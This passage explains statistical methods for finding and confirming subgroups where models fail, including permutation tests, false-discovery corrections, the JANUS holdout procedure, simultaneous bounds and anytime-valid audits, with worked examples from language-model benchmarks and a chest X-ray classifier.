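A permutation test measures how large a lift chance alone can produce. The tester keeps each input's result fixed, shuffles the slice labels across the inputs and recalculates the lift, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a lift at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

For example, a model gets 8 of 20 questions wrong. Six of the questions are long, and the model gets five of those wrong, so the lift is 83% − 21%, or 62 percentage points. There are 38,760 ways to choose six questions out of 20, and 700 of them include at least five errors. No choice gives an equally large lift in the other direction, so the p-value is 700/38,760, or 1.8%.

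Shuffling assumes that inputs are interchangeable if the slice has no effect, but repeated runs on one input are not interchangeable with runs on other inputs. Suppose a model makes stable errors on four of the ten inputs in a slice, while its error rate elsewhere is 20%. Four or more errors in ten inputs would occur by chance 12% of the time. If the tester runs each input 15 times and treats the 150 answers as independent, the 60 errors seem to have a probability of less than one in a million. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, avoids this mistake by keeping all runs on one question together when it calculates uncertainty.

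A tester looking only for stable errors can score each input 1 if the model gave the same wrong answer in every run and 0 otherwise. The test then works the same way.

### Correcting for the number of slices

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 slices and a 5% level, a slice needs a p-value of at most 0.00125, so the long questions in the example above would not pass. The correction limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, whether or not the slices overlap.

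Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict standard. If a method reports $R$ slices and $V$ of them are false alarms, the false discovery rate is the average of $V/R$ over many audits, counting $V/R$ as 0 when the method reports nothing. To keep this rate below $q$, the tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

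$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The first $k$ slices pass. In one of the paper's examples, a trial of two heart attack treatments compared 15 outcomes, and the four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. Bonferroni's limit is 0.05/15 = 0.0033, which only the first three meet. The fourth outcome, mortality, also passes under the new procedure, because its limit there is 4/15 × 0.05 = 0.0133.

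Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but slices often overlap, which makes their tests dependent. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a later variant, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which is valid under any dependence between tests. For 40 tests, its limit is stricter by a factor of 4.3.

All these corrections have to count every slice the program examined, including the ones it discarded. Searching all 59,049 combinations of ten yes/no attributes lowers the Bonferroni limit to less than one in a million. A very strong pattern can still meet that limit. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, half of the data would contain about 25 of the rare inputs and 15 errors on them, which gives a p-value below one in a trillion. Weaker patterns need another approach.

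### Separate data for discovery and checking

If the tester searches one part of the data and tests the result on another, chance patterns in the first part don't affect the test. Siegl and colleagues do this for models that sort cases into two classes. Their program searches for slices in one dataset, then uses a second dataset to compare each slice with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance. If the search returns five slices, the correction for multiple tests has to cover only those five, not every combination searched.

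Splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for each step. All runs on one input have to stay in the same part, because otherwise the same stable error could be used both to find the slice and to confirm it. The holdout data can be used only once, because a tester who adjusts the slice after seeing the result and tests it again on the same data is searching there too.

### JANUS

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a procedure designed for language models that combines a holdout check with shuffled comparisons. The tester first fixes a list of yes/no properties, such as "the question is longer than the median", without looking at the errors in the data to be searched. The program then splits the questions into discovery and holdout sets and calculates each property's lift on the discovery set.

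It then makes decoys. For each decoy, it picks a property at random and shuffles its yes/no values across the questions, which keeps the group sizes but breaks any link with the errors. Let $L$ be the number of real properties, $K$ the number of decoys, and $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ the numbers of real properties and decoys whose lift, ignoring its sign, is at least $\tau$. The estimated share of false findings, or false discovery proportion, is

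$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(\tau) = \frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))}$$

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is no more than 10%. For example, with ten properties and 200 decoys, six properties can pass together if at most 12 decoys reach the threshold, since 10/200 × 12/6 = 0.10.

Finally, JANUS calculates the lift of each selected property on the holdout set. It confirms a pattern if both groups contain enough questions, the same group still has more errors, and the difference is at least 10 percentage points.

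### A test with known difficulties

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions they built for Claude Haiku 4.5. For each question, the model had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. In the easy version, one table listed the code for each project. In the hard version, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. In several errors, it returned the vendor or the subsidiary, as if it had stopped partway.

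The model got 58 questions wrong, and JANUS confirmed six patterns. Lifts are in percentage points.

| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lookup chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
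| Long chain and similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain and tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five are mostly one pattern, because any group made up only of long-chain questions will have a higher error rate than a group that includes all the easy ones. Long-chain questions with tables written as running text had a lower error rate than long-chain questions in general (57.5% against 65%), so the running text evidently didn't add to the difficulty. Confirming a combination therefore doesn't show that every part of it matters.

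The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10%, applied to ordinary permutation tests, selected the same six properties. Only four had a p-value of 0.05 or less on the discovery set, so the other two must have had values between 0.05 and 0.06. Repantis and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 different random splits of the same answers. JANUS confirmed the long chain in all 200, but confirmed three of the other patterns in only 132 to 144.

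### Two benchmarks without a confirmed pattern

The researchers then used two public benchmarks. MuSiQue has questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 has questions about long documents, although only shorter ones were suitable here. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 66 of 150 MuSiQue questions and 59 of 115 LongBench questions wrong. JANUS tested seven properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench, and confirmed none.

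SliceLine, the algorithm that searches combinations of recorded attributes, returned groups with high error rates, 55–57% on MuSiQue and 85–93% on LongBench. The MuSiQue groups are not far above the overall error rate of 44%. The LongBench groups look more serious, but JANUS tested only single properties, not those combinations. The groups are therefore unconfirmed, but JANUS's result doesn't show that they are due to chance.

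A separate analysis of LongBench shows how selection can exaggerate a pattern. Of 34 properties, 20 had a discovery lift of at least 10 points in either direction. Only a high density of names and similar phrases stood out from the decoys, and it was associated with an error rate 36 points lower. Its p-value of 0.008 would be convincing if this were the only property tested, but it rose to 0.28 after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for 34 tests. On the holdout set, the difference shrank to 5 points.

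### False reports and missed patterns

Repantis and colleagues counted false reports by shuffling the errors, so that no property had any real connection with them, and repeating each audit 50,000 times. They also ran simulations in which one property raised the error rate from 40% to a higher value, and counted how often JANUS confirmed that property. The table uses each audit's size and settings.

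| Settings | False report, JANUS | False report, Benjamini-Hochberg | 5-point pattern confirmed | 10-point pattern confirmed | 15-point pattern confirmed | Difference needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | about 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | about 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | about 46–47 points |

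Both methods had the same holdout check. Without it, JANUS would have selected at least one false pattern in 23% of the LongBench audits, mostly because there were so few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a single property passes only if its lift is larger than every decoy's. When no pattern is real, the properties behave like 41 more decoys, so one of them should have the largest of the 141 lifts about 29% of the time. Using 1,000 decoys reduced false selections to 9.8% and false confirmations to 3.7%.

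Adding decoys requires no further answers from the model, so there is little reason to use only 100. For a fixed list of yes/no properties, a tester can calculate exact p-values without decoys. Repantis and colleagues don't claim that JANUS is better than Benjamini-Hochberg. They measured power only for JANUS, so it's unclear whether its extra false reports come with a better chance of finding real patterns.

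The low power matters more when interpreting the two empty results. Power is the chance of detecting a pattern that exists. A property that raised the error rate from 40% to 55% would be important to users, but JANUS would miss it more than nine times out of ten in an audit of this size. The simulated properties each applied to half the questions, and rarer ones are harder to detect. So if an audit of 115 or 150 questions finds nothing, the model may still have a failing subgroup.

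Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of holdout questions $n_h$. Let $\pi$ be the slice's share of the questions, $p_0$ the error rate outside it, $\delta$ the true lift and $c$ the smallest lift that counts. Then

$$n_h \gtrsim \frac{z^2}{(\delta-c)^2}\left[\frac{(p_0+\delta)(1-p_0-\delta)}{\pi} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right]$$

with $z = 0.84$ for an 80% chance of passing the holdout check. A 15-point lift over a base rate of 40% needs about 280 holdout questions if the slice contains half of them, and nearly 1,500 if it contains 5%. The discovery set comes on top of that. No sample size helps with a true lift of exactly 10 points, which passes the 10-point minimum only about half the time. For smaller lifts, a larger sample makes confirmation less likely.

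### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

A tester may want to estimate how badly the model could do on each subgroup, as well as identify which subgroups fail. If the tester computes a separate interval for each of 40 subgroups, and each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, at least one probably will. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The tester can then pick the worst subgroup after seeing the results and still rely on its bound.

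For a subgroup $G$, let $\hat\epsilon(G)$ be the observed error rate minus a target, such as the overall error rate. Let $\hat P(G)$ be the subgroup's share of the data and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores. With the settings that Cherian and Candès recommend, the lower bound for any subgroup with at least 1% of the data is

$$\hat\epsilon(G) - t^*\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{\hat P(G)}}$$

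The number $t^*$ comes from the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing data with replacement. For each new sample, the program calculates how far every subgroup's result moved, adjusted for the subgroup's size, and records the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these largest movements is $t^*$. For 40 non-overlapping subgroups of equal size, the margin is about 1.8 times as wide as for a single subgroup. The increase is smaller if the subgroups overlap, because their results then move together.

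A lower bound above zero shows that a subgroup does worse than the target. An upper bound, built the same way, can certify that a subgroup is not much worse. Small subgroups rarely get a useful certificate, because below 1% of the data, halving a subgroup's size makes its margin four times as wide.

In one simulation, the method certified only 15% of the subgroups it should have certified when there were 100 data points, and 74% when there were 1,600. The guarantee is exact only for large samples. With 100 data points, bounds meant to be jointly correct 90% of the time were jointly correct in 84% of trials.

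Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when the aim is only to flag possible failures, since wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. They prove that the procedure works in large samples for overlapping subgroups if each answer is scored as right or wrong and the target is known in advance. They applied it to the records of 6,781 people rated by COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to find groups that were wrongly rated high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, so age mattered as well as race, the factor earlier work had emphasised.

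### Audits that choose cases along the way

Searches like ProbeLLM's use earlier failures to choose the next question. Ordinary p-values don't account for this, or for stopping as soon as the result looks significant. A tester who keeps asking questions and recalculates the p-value after each answer will eventually get a significant result, even if nothing is wrong.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, replace the p-value with the winnings from a series of bets. The hypothesis is that the model reaches an accuracy of at least $a$ in every subgroup above a minimum size. The tester starts with 1 unit, chooses a subgroup, draws a case from it and bets that the accuracy there is only $a - d$. After $t$ cases with results $Y_1, \dots, Y_t$, the tester has

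$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{p(Y_k;\, a-d)}{p(Y_k;\, a)}$$

where $p(Y_k; \gamma)$ is the probability of that result at accuracy $\gamma$. With $a = 0.83$ and $d = 0.20$, a wrong answer multiplies the winnings by 0.37/0.17, or 2.18, and a right one by 0.63/0.83, or 0.76. Six wrong and six right answers bring the total to 20.3. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, whichever subgroups the tester chooses and whenever the tester stops.

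Zhou and colleagues tested this on a language model system that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. A program that adjusted its choices after each result increasingly chose cases from the weak categories, although it wasn't given the category of any case. Reaching 20 shows that some subgroup fails but doesn't identify which one.

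The method also includes a test for when a model has passed. In simulations with a planted weakness, fixed testing plans often passed the flawed model because they rarely tested the inputs where it was weak, so a pass from such a plan is weak evidence that a model is sound.

### Hidden subgroups in chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (October 2026) used discovery and holdout data on a much larger scale. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard neural network for images, to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, and tested this classifier rather than a language model.

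One study used a version of Domino to form 15 groups from 22,263 images, then assigned 22,281 other images to the same groups and measured accuracy only on this second set. It compared each group with all remaining images and applied a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 groups and ranged from 61% to 92%. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 95% when the images were instead grouped by recorded attributes such as age, sex and type of X-ray. With hundreds or thousands of images in each group, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

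They can still be partly a product of how the algorithm forms groups. In the group with 61% accuracy, the classifier called almost every image positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but recognised only 2% of the normal ones. Domino may have grouped false alarms together, as with the skin lesions in the earlier study, and it will do the same with new images. Bissoto and colleagues found no recorded attribute that explained this group.

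Other groups were more useful. One contained many images with pacemakers, so the researchers retrained the classifier to do better on that group. On images with pacemakers, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on enlarged and normal hearts) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. That comparison used labels for only 200 images, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for a gain of this size.
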